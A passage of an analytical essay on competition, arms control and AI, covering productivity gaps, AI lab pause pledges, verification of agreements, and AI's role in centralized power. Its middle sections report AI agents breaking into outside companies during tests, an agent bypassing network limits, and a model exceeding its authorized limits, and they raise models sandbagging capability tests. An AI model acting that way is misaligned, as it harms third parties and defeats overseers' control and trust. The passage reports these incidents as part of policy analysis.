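Economists can estimate how strong selection is by comparing firms that make the same kind of product. *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), by Chad Syverson, does this using *total factor productivity*, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labor, equipment and materials. In a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes about 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios above five in China and India.

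By comparison, Marx's innovator spends 8½ pence on each article and his rival spends 11 pence, only 1.29 times as much, yet this is enough to ruin the rival. Real plants with a much larger disadvantage stay open, at least for a time, so competition in most industries must be less severe than in his example.

Part of the measured gap may not be real. Statisticians often know a plant's sales but not how many items it sold, so a plant that can charge high prices looks more productive than it is. Weak plants may also pay lower wages, serve customers nobody else wants, or have owners who accept a poor return. The weakest plants in one year are also not all permanently weak. Syverson reports that a plant's productivity in one year predicts its productivity in the next, with a coefficient of about 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.8, a plant 30 percent below average would on average be about 11 percent below after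 five years, if it survives.

Syverson's earlier study of ready-mixed concrete shows that the strength of competition matters. Concrete is expensive to transport, so plants compete mostly with others nearby. Syverson found fewer very unproductive plants, and smaller productivity differences between plants, in areas where construction was denser and customers could switch suppliers more easily. A plant in a remote town may therefore be able to do without a new machine that a plant in a large city has to buy.

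The survival of weak firms is good evidence that a firm can stay open for years without an advantage worth tens of percent. It is weaker evidence that firms can refuse a technology on principle, because most weak plants probably didn't choose to be unproductive, and unproductive plants do close more often than productive ones. An owner who knowingly gives up a 20 percent cost advantage needs another strength to offset it, and each further refusal uses up more of that strength.

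### Information tools and decision rights

A technology that a firm has to buy may still not concentrate power inside the firm. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen start from the idea that workers handle the problems they understand and refer the rest to a superior. Better information lets workers solve more problems themselves, while a tool that makes communication easier lets them refer more problems up.

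Bloom and his colleagues studied American and European manufacturers. Plant managers had more freedom over decisions such as hiring and investment where the firm used enterprise resource planning, software that collects data on a company's stock, orders and production. Workers had more say where they used computers for design and manufacturing. Internal networks that made communication easier were associated with less autonomy for both managers and workers.

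Firms that already trusted their managers might have been more likely to buy planning software. To account for this, Bloom and his colleagues also used each firm's distance from where the software originated and differences in telecommunications costs caused by regulation. The results became stronger. This is fairly good evidence that different computer technologies have different effects on who makes decisions, though the study covers factories before generative AI.

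AI can support both local and centralized decision-making. It can give a plant manager an engineer's knowledge, or give headquarters a summary of what every plant manager is doing. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig make a theoretical argument that AI could favor centralization by turning local knowledge into data that a distant office can process. This would weaken Hayek's argument for dispersing decisions.

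*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, which found that one person with AI did about as well on a product development task as two people without it. AI thus gave individuals some of the expertise they would otherwise have needed from a colleague. But the experiment didn't measure who could approve a product or spend the company's money. A firm might let employees do more work alone while its executives use the same systems to supervise them more closely.

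### What firms have gained from AI so far

Most American firms still tell the Census Bureau that they don't use AI. The share that say they do rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (August 2026). Each firm counts equally in this figure, whether it is a small plumbing business or a large bank. The figure is evidence that many firms can decline AI for now, but it doesn't show that banks can, or that plumbing businesses will still be able to in five years.

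Large companies are adopting AI faster than they are reporting profits from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 percent. If competition were already eliminating firms without AI, more adopters should be reporting a gain. Executives may be adopting AI because they expect an advantage later, or because they are copying companies they admire, but the survey can't separate these motives.

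Software should be one of the first industries to show a competitive effect, because AI is good at writing code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of new software by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Much of the extra code therefore never reached customers, and customers didn't want much more software than before.

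Software firms may still have to use AI just to keep their share of downloads. If the total number of downloads is nearly fixed, a firm that releases more may take users from one that releases less. But the total would look the same if AI had made no difference to who won customers. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to track the downloads of similar firms with and without AI and check whether the adopters gained what the others lost.

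### Companies that build AI

AI developers face a more direct form of the same pressure, and some had written down in advance when they would stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

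Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge resembles the case of British electricity, because there is a record of what the company preferred before it gave way. Anthropic had not lost its market when it changed its policy, so it was acting in anticipation of that loss. But dropping the pledge also suited its commercial interests, so we can't tell from the change alone how reluctant it was.

If every leading developer pauses only when it has a significant lead, pausing is least likely when the race is closest. Two companies that are close will both continue, even if both would rather pause. When one is far ahead, only that one pauses.

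Developers nevertheless paused some work unilaterally in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organizations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

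In September OpenAI paused again. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that an agent had got around a network restriction during training. Days later Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. OpenAI did not have a comfortable lead at the time, as Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index of model performance.

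A leading developer can hold back even when it isn't ahead of its rivals, at least for a while. But such decisions probably sacrifice less than they seem to. In a September 2026 analysis of its capabilities index, Epoch AI estimated that the best score rises by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a company that made no progress for two weeks would fall about half a point behind. OpenAI also kept GPT-6 Astra on the market.

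Going ahead was also risky. Customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a developer whose agents break into other companies can expect lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for much the same reasons a carmaker delays a car with bad brakes. The heads of both companies also called in September for the industry to coordinate its pace, which suggests that neither thought his company could slow down for long by itself. It would be better evidence that developers are free to decline if a company kept a reliable and profitable model off the market for a year while its rivals sold theirs.

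## Agreements among rivals to hold back

A state or company that would lose too much by holding back alone may be able to hold back if its rivals agree to do the same. Whether such an agreement lasts depends on what each side wants, how soon it would notice cheating, and how it could respond.

### When a promise is enough

Suppose Alder and Birch meet before either has the new weapon, and both promise to do without it. Each state then ends every year in one of four positions, and game theorists give the value of each position a letter:

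- *T*, the temptation, is the value of having the weapon when the rival does not.
- *R*, the reward, is the value of a year in which neither has it.
- *P*, the punishment, is the value of a year in which both have it.
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, is the value of a year in which only the rival has it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* is the highest payoff, followed by *R*, *P* and *S*. Say they are 10, 6, 4 and 0. If Birch keeps its promise to hold back, Alder gets 10 by arming and 6 by holding back. If Birch breaks its promise, Alder gets 4 by arming and 0 by holding back. Alder therefore arms, whatever it expects Birch to do. Birch reasons the same way, so each gets 4 when both could have had 6.

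Now suppose that both assemblies dislike standing armies so much that being the only one armed is worth just 5. This makes the game a *stag hunt*, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one can leave and catch a hare alone. Each state now prefers to hold back if the other does. But if Alder thinks Birch will keep its promise with probability *q*, it expects 6*q* from holding back and 5*q* + 4(1 − *q*) from arming, so it holds back only if *q* is at least 80 percent. Two peaceful states that are each 70 percent sure of the other will both arm. Exchanging visits, or anything else that makes them surer of each other, can solve this, but it would not help in the prisoner's dilemma.

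### When the threat of retaliation is enough

States in a prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate if they face the same choice every year, because each can punish the other later. Suppose Alder threatens to arm permanently if Birch ever cheats. Let *δ* be the weight Birch puts on next year compared with this year, which is lower if Birch is impatient or thinks the rivalry may soon end. If Birch keeps its promise forever, it gets

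*R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)*.

If it cheats, it gets *T* this year and *P* in every later year, or *T + δP / (1 − δ)*. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

*R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)*.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives *R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP*, and rearranging gives

*δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)*.

With the original payoffs, *δ* has to be at least (10 − 6) / (10 − 4), or about 0.67. If Birch's *δ* is 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 60 and cheating 46, so Birch keeps it. If its *δ* is 0.5, keeping the promise is worth 12 and cheating 14.

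This calculation assumes that Alder notices within a year. If it takes *n* years, Birch collects 10 in each of them, and *δⁿ* has to be at least 0.67 for the agreement to hold. With a *δ* of 0.9, the agreement survives a delay of three years (0.73) but not four (0.66). A stronger weapon shortens the time Alder has to notice. If having the weapon alone were worth 30 instead of 10, Alder would have to notice within about nine months.

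The threat is also empty if Birch can use the weapon to conquer Alder before Alder responds. And permanent retaliation is dangerous when governments make mistakes. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that one side wrongly accuses the other, the agreement will last about twenty years on average even if nobody cheats.

### What else inspectors see

Governments that fear secret cheating could let each other's inspectors in, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why, given that the world spends about 2 percent of its output on armed forces. In their main model, only one state might arm, while the other watches it and can respond by arming or attacking. Their appendix extends the results to the case where both states might arm.

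Suppose Birch is the state that might arm. In each period, its secret effort succeeds with probability *λ* and costs *k*. If the effort hasn't succeeded yet, Alder detects it with probability *τ*. Let *V* be what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and *G* what Birch gains from having the weapon rather than getting caught. Even if Alder gives Birch the whole saving as a reward for keeping the agreement, Birch will keep it only if

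*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ δλG − k*.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is what Birch can expect from cheating. If *δ* is 0.9, *λ* is 0.2, *k* is 1 and *V* is 10, Alder needs a 36 percent chance of detecting the effort when the weapon is worth 30 to Birch, and an 86 percent chance when it is worth 50.

Birch can raise that chance as high as necessary by admitting more inspectors. If the inspectors learned only whether Birch was arming, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon. But inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn where its guards stand and what else it holds. Coe and Vaynman argue that agreements fail when the inspection needed to reassure one side would reveal enough for that side to attack or outarm the other.

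Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 is their most striking case. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had abandoned his nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and he had suspended those programs by 1996. But the United States was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory. Recordings that American forces later captured show his officials discussing whether further inspections would endanger the regime. American leaders took his obstruction as evidence that he still had something to hide, and invaded in 2003.

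In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to check compliance with a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles while protecting military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The 1987 treaty allowed intrusive but more limited visits. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

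Coe and Vaynman say the rivalries they study account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But these rivalries include only a handful of negotiations, and the governments involved may have had other reasons to refuse. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), policymakers have often pursued disarmament, stability and an advantage over their rivals at the same time. A government that wants an advantage may reject equal limits even if inspection is harmless. Coe and Vaynman answer that it should still prefer to get the advantage by agreement, which is cheaper. But its rival would then have to accept being weaker.

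### Ships, germs, gas and bombs

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships and similar large warships for every five tons that Britain and the United States could each keep. The signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and stopped building new ones for most of the next decade. They didn't need inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily watch the shipyards. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long "from one source or another."

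The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. An airliner factory could quickly switch to making bombers, so verifying a limit would have required inspectors inside factories and depots. British officials opposed inspections, partly because inspectors would have found out how small Britain's stocks of war materials were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

The table compares the naval treaty with four other agreements.

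| Agreement | Value of the weapon to governments at the time | Ease of detecting violations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Very high | Easy | Limits lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low to the United States, high to the Soviet Union | Very hard | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program |
| Chemical weapons, 1925 and 1993 | Moderate, lower against troops with masks | Hard before use, easier afterward | Rivals with large stocks mostly refrained; declared stocks gone by 2023 |
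| Nuclear weapons, 1968 | Very high | Fairly easy for fuel production, hard for work on the bomb itself | Nine states have them |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | High in Europe | Hard by satellite, easier with inspectors | Destroyed by 1991; the United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |

The Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but set up no inspections. President Richard Nixon had already given up the American program in 1969. His advisers thought germ weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons anyway. Soviet leaders signed the convention and then built up a program that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.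 The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted to the program only in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, saying it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheaters.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. This was close to the repeated game, and the results were much as the theory would predict. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans possession too. Its inspectors can visit on short notice, but their hosts may cover equipment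 unrelated to the ban. Syria joined in 2013 after a nerve gas attack, and international investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep their weapons for the time being and requires its other members to go without. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Most of the countries that could have built it did not, even though it is the most powerful weapon in existence. But many of them were allies under American protection. South Korea and Taiwan both began secret work on a bomb, and the United States pressed them to stop. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) describes Cold War arms control as partly a way for the two superpowers to contain challenges to their dominance. To the extent that this is right, the treaty depended on two strong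 states restraining weaker ones as well as on rivals restraining themselves.

### Whether states give up only what they don't need

Nixon's decision on germ weapons supports the view that governments sign away only weapons they don't value. But the biological agreement failed even though one side saw little value in the weapons, because the other side did value them and could hide what it was doing.

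The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best counterexample. Most admirals at the time thought battleships decided who controlled the sea, and the three leading naval powers were in an expensive race to build them. Unlike the Tokugawa shoguns, who had already defeated everyone who might have used guns against them, these powers faced rivals of roughly similar strength. None of them depended on another for protection, yet they gave up ships they had started to build.

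The treaty limited battleships rather than banning them, so each navy kept a powerful fleet. That made the treaty easier to enforce, because a few secret battleships matter less to a rival that already has fifteen than to one that has none. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred. The naval powers also shifted some of their rivalry to cruisers, which the treaty restricted in size but not in number. Japanese officers came to resent their lower allowance, and after Japan left the treaty, the race resumed. The powers held back for nearly fifteen years on a weapon they all wanted, but this depended on cheating being slow and visible and on every signatory finding the terms tolerable.

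### Slowing AI companies together

AI companies should find it easier than states to hold each other to an agreement, because a government can punish a company that cheats. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Under his plan, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing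 to hold back their products.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied the same day that he agreed about the pace and that his company would also admit evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Altman committed only to the step that each company can take alone. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models.

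Evaluators could ease the inspection problem between companies. Coe and Vaynman suggest that rivals can use a third party who reveals only whether each is keeping the agreement. A company would not let a competitor's engineers watch it train a model, but it might admit evaluators who don't work for a competitor. It would still have to trust them, since they would see methods that competitors would pay a lot to learn.

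At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump prefers for AI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. If the companies are in a stag hunt, the auditor's reports might give each of them enough confidence that the others are slowing down to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would gain by going faster even if the others slowed down, so the reports would give it no reason to stop.

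By November 30, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks on its own, and Amodei was asking for a law. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," he wrote, as quoted in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes, among other things, that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to build the next one. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose it if it alone waited 90 days. If every company has to wait, their order need not change, so each might support a law requiring a wait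 that it would not undertake alone.

The waiting period would depend heavily on evaluators to check compliance, because only people inside a company can tell whether its engineers are already using the new model. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Such limits would require the companies and the government to agree on how to measure capability, and a developer might have an incentive to make its model perform badly on the test.

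Other critics want much more than a slowdown. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Extending such a ban to China would require closer monitoring than a slowdown, because one secret system would be worth far more if nobody else had anything like it. A ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred for the same reason. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example while leading the field also leads other companies to race. If so, a company that asks for restraint while trying to stay ahead makes its rivals less confident that it will hold back.

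### Washington and Beijing

An American law could also leave American companies worried about Chinese ones, and Trump has given this as a reason not to regulate. In May 2026 he postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of new models and said that "we're leading China" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that (Ferguson, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he said the United States opposed "globalist regulation" or anything else that would control or stifle the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He seems to prefer being ahead to a mutual slowdown, which would make the rivalry a prisoner's dilemma from his side, though politicians often exaggerate such preferences before a negotiation.

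Ferguson, a historian, argued in June for a détente based on AI arms control but saw little sign that the United States and China would agree to one. In September both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of these measures requires either side to slow down, but they could prevent some false alarms that might destroy a later agreement to do so.

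Trump met Xi Jinping on the day he spoke in Shenzhen against regulation. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterward that the two had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

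Bessent mentioned no way to check compliance, and it is hard to think of one. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, said in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that American warships have long had missile defenses that find and shoot down targets by themselves once the crew switches them to automatic. If other weapons work the same way, a navy that had kept its promise for years could break it in a second. Scharre expects pressure for speed to push humans out of more decisions over the coming decades, even if commanders would rather keep them, and he considers a ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic. The promise may last longer for decisions such as starting a war, where a government has strong reasons of its own to keep a person in charge.

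In the same week, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Amodei also wants to combine talks with export controls. The controls may preserve an American lead, but they make a mutual slowdown less attractive to China because it would be agreeing to stay behind. Japan accepted similar terms in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, then renounced the treaty in 1934.

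### Counting chips

A limit on computing power is probably the closest AI equivalent to a limit on battleships, because developers need very large numbers of specialized chips to train the most capable models. Satellites can see a large data center, which takes many months to build and uses as much electricity as a city. But data centers are more like the aircraft factories of the 1930s than like shipyards, because their use is hard to see from outside. A satellite can't tell whether the chips inside are training a banned model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

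Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check compliance. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the numbers learned so far by the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would take snapshots from a sample of chips and check that the recorded runs could have produced them. Governments would also have to track who bought chips, so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock. Shavit designed the system to keep the developer's models and data confidential, much as the sensor at the missile factory protected the designs of permitted Soviet missiles.

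The main difficulty is that inspectors must be able to trust the chips and find nearly all of them. Amodei supports a bill in Congress that would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, according to The Business Times. The bill is meant to enforce export controls, but the records could also help verify an international limit. The controls may also make verification harder, because outsiders would find it more difficult to count chips that China makes itself. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it may still buy because it was trying to develop its own.

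Better methods could also let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips each year, so any limit would need regular revision. An inspector who copied a model could take most of its value, whereas a spy who photographed a battleship still had to build one. To agree to limits, the Chinese or American government would therefore need to be much more confident that the checks protected its secrets than the naval powers needed to be in 1922.

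## Whether AI's advantage requires centralized power

A country that has to use AI to keep up with its rivals may not have to put it under central control. Many companies could own the systems that its army, hospitals and tax offices use, courts could forbid particular uses, and the legislature could approve the funding each year. When Alder's example forced Birch to adopt the new weapon, only 3 of the 35 points of protection that Birch gained depended on central control. To find the equivalent figure for AI, we have to compare two countries that both use it, one where control is centralized and one where it is dispersed.

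### Three arguments for compulsion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies and governments without any AI system seizing power. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower than one that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers, so it will lose business. A government that relies on people for defense and economic growth will fall behind one that hands more of the work to AI. If some countries give up these gains to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence.

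In the argument that competition compels adoption, power passes from people to machines, which could happen in ten thousand separate companies without anyone gaining control over all of them. Kulveit and colleagues do connect AI to centralized rule. They argue that if AI generates most of the taxable income and does most of the police work, citizens lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, soldiers and police, and a ruler can ignore them much more easily. They compare this to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people.

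Oil has helped many governments avoid answering to their citizens, but it has not made them so strong that rival states had to copy their form of government. AI would compel centralization only if governments became stronger by excluding their citizens, or at least by concentrating control. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, cites a 2024 argument by MacInnes and others that some inventions make unequal states more competitive. Whether AI is one of them is an empirical question, and the paper is theoretical.

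In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from anarchy among states, as Waltz does. They expect AI agents to do the work of skilled employees, so a country's strength would depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI. If only one country had superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, that country might develop weapons that nobody else could counter, and its surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime."

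In their account, a winner could use its power to impose this regime after its victory. They don't claim that a country has to become totalitarian to win. They also think that a threatened state, instead of copying its rival, can deter the rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If it works, Birch can hold Alder back without building the same system. The threat of sabotage might even be a reason not to centralize, because one huge project is easier to find and sabotage than twenty smaller ones.

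Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that AI is inevitable and that any nation that declines it will quickly fall far behind. They accept that governments can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, as the United States did with nuclear power, or one whose benefits take decades to arrive, such as human cloning. But they think AI has no substitute and that its benefits will come fast. They also expect AI that replaces workers to beat AI that assists them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

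Barnett and colleagues argue that competition compels adoption and automation, but they make no case for centralized control. Even if they are right, a thousand households could each own a robot, or a single company could own all the robots and rent them out.

### Whether dispersed AI could compete

Luke Drago answers Barnett and colleagues in *Technocalvinism*, named after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that civilizations all arrived at independently. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, even though people could have pushed carts. Like Maas, he objects that determinists can explain away any technology that people declined. But no neighbor was using carts against the Aztecs, so their example, like the Marshall Islanders' stick charts, is weak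 evidence that people can refuse a technology under pressure.

Drago's better example is renewable energy. Solar power was once far more expensive than coal, but governments subsidized it, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and it can now compete. He thinks AI that keeps power dispersed could become competitive in the same way, and he suggests three kinds. One is a personal model that works only for its user and learns from what that person knows. Another is cheap AI that small groups run on their own computers. The last is a collection of powerful but narrow tools, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He believes these together might perform as well as a "singleton", a single dominant system.

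Unlike the Mechanize essay, Drago's argument addresses the centralization advantage directly. But it is a forecast, and he says he can't guarantee it. He co-founded a company that builds personal models, so each side has a product to sell. His case also relied partly on AI agents being clumsy in 2025, when tools that assisted people were more useful. Agents have improved a lot since then. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

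The solar example also has a limit. Governments could support solar power for decades because they had coal to use in the meantime, and falling behind in solar panels did not expose a country to invasion. A country that backs the weaker kind of AI while it improves may have less time. Drago sees another deadline, because people can pay for tools that help them compete only while they still have incomes.

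### Information and planning

The best-known argument that AI favors central control is that it could let governments collect the knowledge that Hayek said no ministry could. Harari (2018) argues in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* that dictatorships' wish to gather all information and power in one place, which used to be a weakness, "may become their decisive advantage."

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, reply that autocrats have trouble getting honest information. An official whose promotion depends on the harvest has a reason to exaggerate it, and AI trained on his reports will learn the exaggeration. In a democracy, journalists, opposition parties and courts might expose the mistake. Where nobody dares to, the government may act on the AI's output, collect more false reports about the results, and train the next version on those. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated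 data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, described the article's claims as plausible rather than proven, and pointed to a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student.

Yang studied 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge how politically sensitive a post was. He found that self-censorship badly weakened AI of this kind, because people had stopped writing the things censors most needed it to recognize. Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped, but its accuracy improved significantly with posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where people wrote more freely.

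More data may not help if people hide their views. Suppose 30 percent of people are angry with the government but only a tenth of them say so. A survey of 1,000 posts would find about 3 percent angry, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. A survey of 10 million posts would reduce the margin to about a hundredth of a point, but the estimate would still be about 3 percent instead of 30.

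Yang's study concerns political speech, where people have the most reason to lie, so it doesn't refute Harari's argument about planning in general. Fear doesn't distort satellite photographs of wheat fields, and meters on a power grid are hard to fake on a large scale. Central planners with good AI might therefore do much better at running railways than at learning what the public thinks. But a dispersed system can use satellites and meters too. Hospitals can train a shared model without handing over patients' records if each trains it on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Pooling information doesn't always require centralizing authority, although a dictator might save the time it takes to negotiate such arrangements.

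Leaders also have to act on what they learn. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* presents a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes a dictator safer for now but makes losing power worse for him, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, and nobody competent is left to stop a disastrous war. An AI adviser would have no career to protect, but a ruler who dismisses generals for bad news could also have engineers retrain an AI that keeps delivering it.

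### Surveillance

The best data on AI and autocracy concern facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news records of local unrest with government purchasing contracts and the software that AI companies registered with the state. According to TerraDaily, the sample covered 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million contracts.

They first found that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest, mostly in the next quarter. A booming city might have both more protests and a richer police force, so they also used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious effect on police budgets, and got similar results. Agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police staff and shifted toward skilled desk jobs. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI can make a government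 less dependent on the people who enforce its orders.

It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because the police bought it where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings protests, and found that it brought less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other government offices made no such difference, so it is unlikely that these places had less unrest simply because they were more modern. However, the records of unrest come from news reports, so cities with more police AI would look calmer than they were if they also had tighter control over the news.

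The companies gained too. Two years after its first police contract from an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of this software was for commercial customers, and the company was three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and innovation in AI can strengthen each other, though they don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI or its AI industry mainly on repression.

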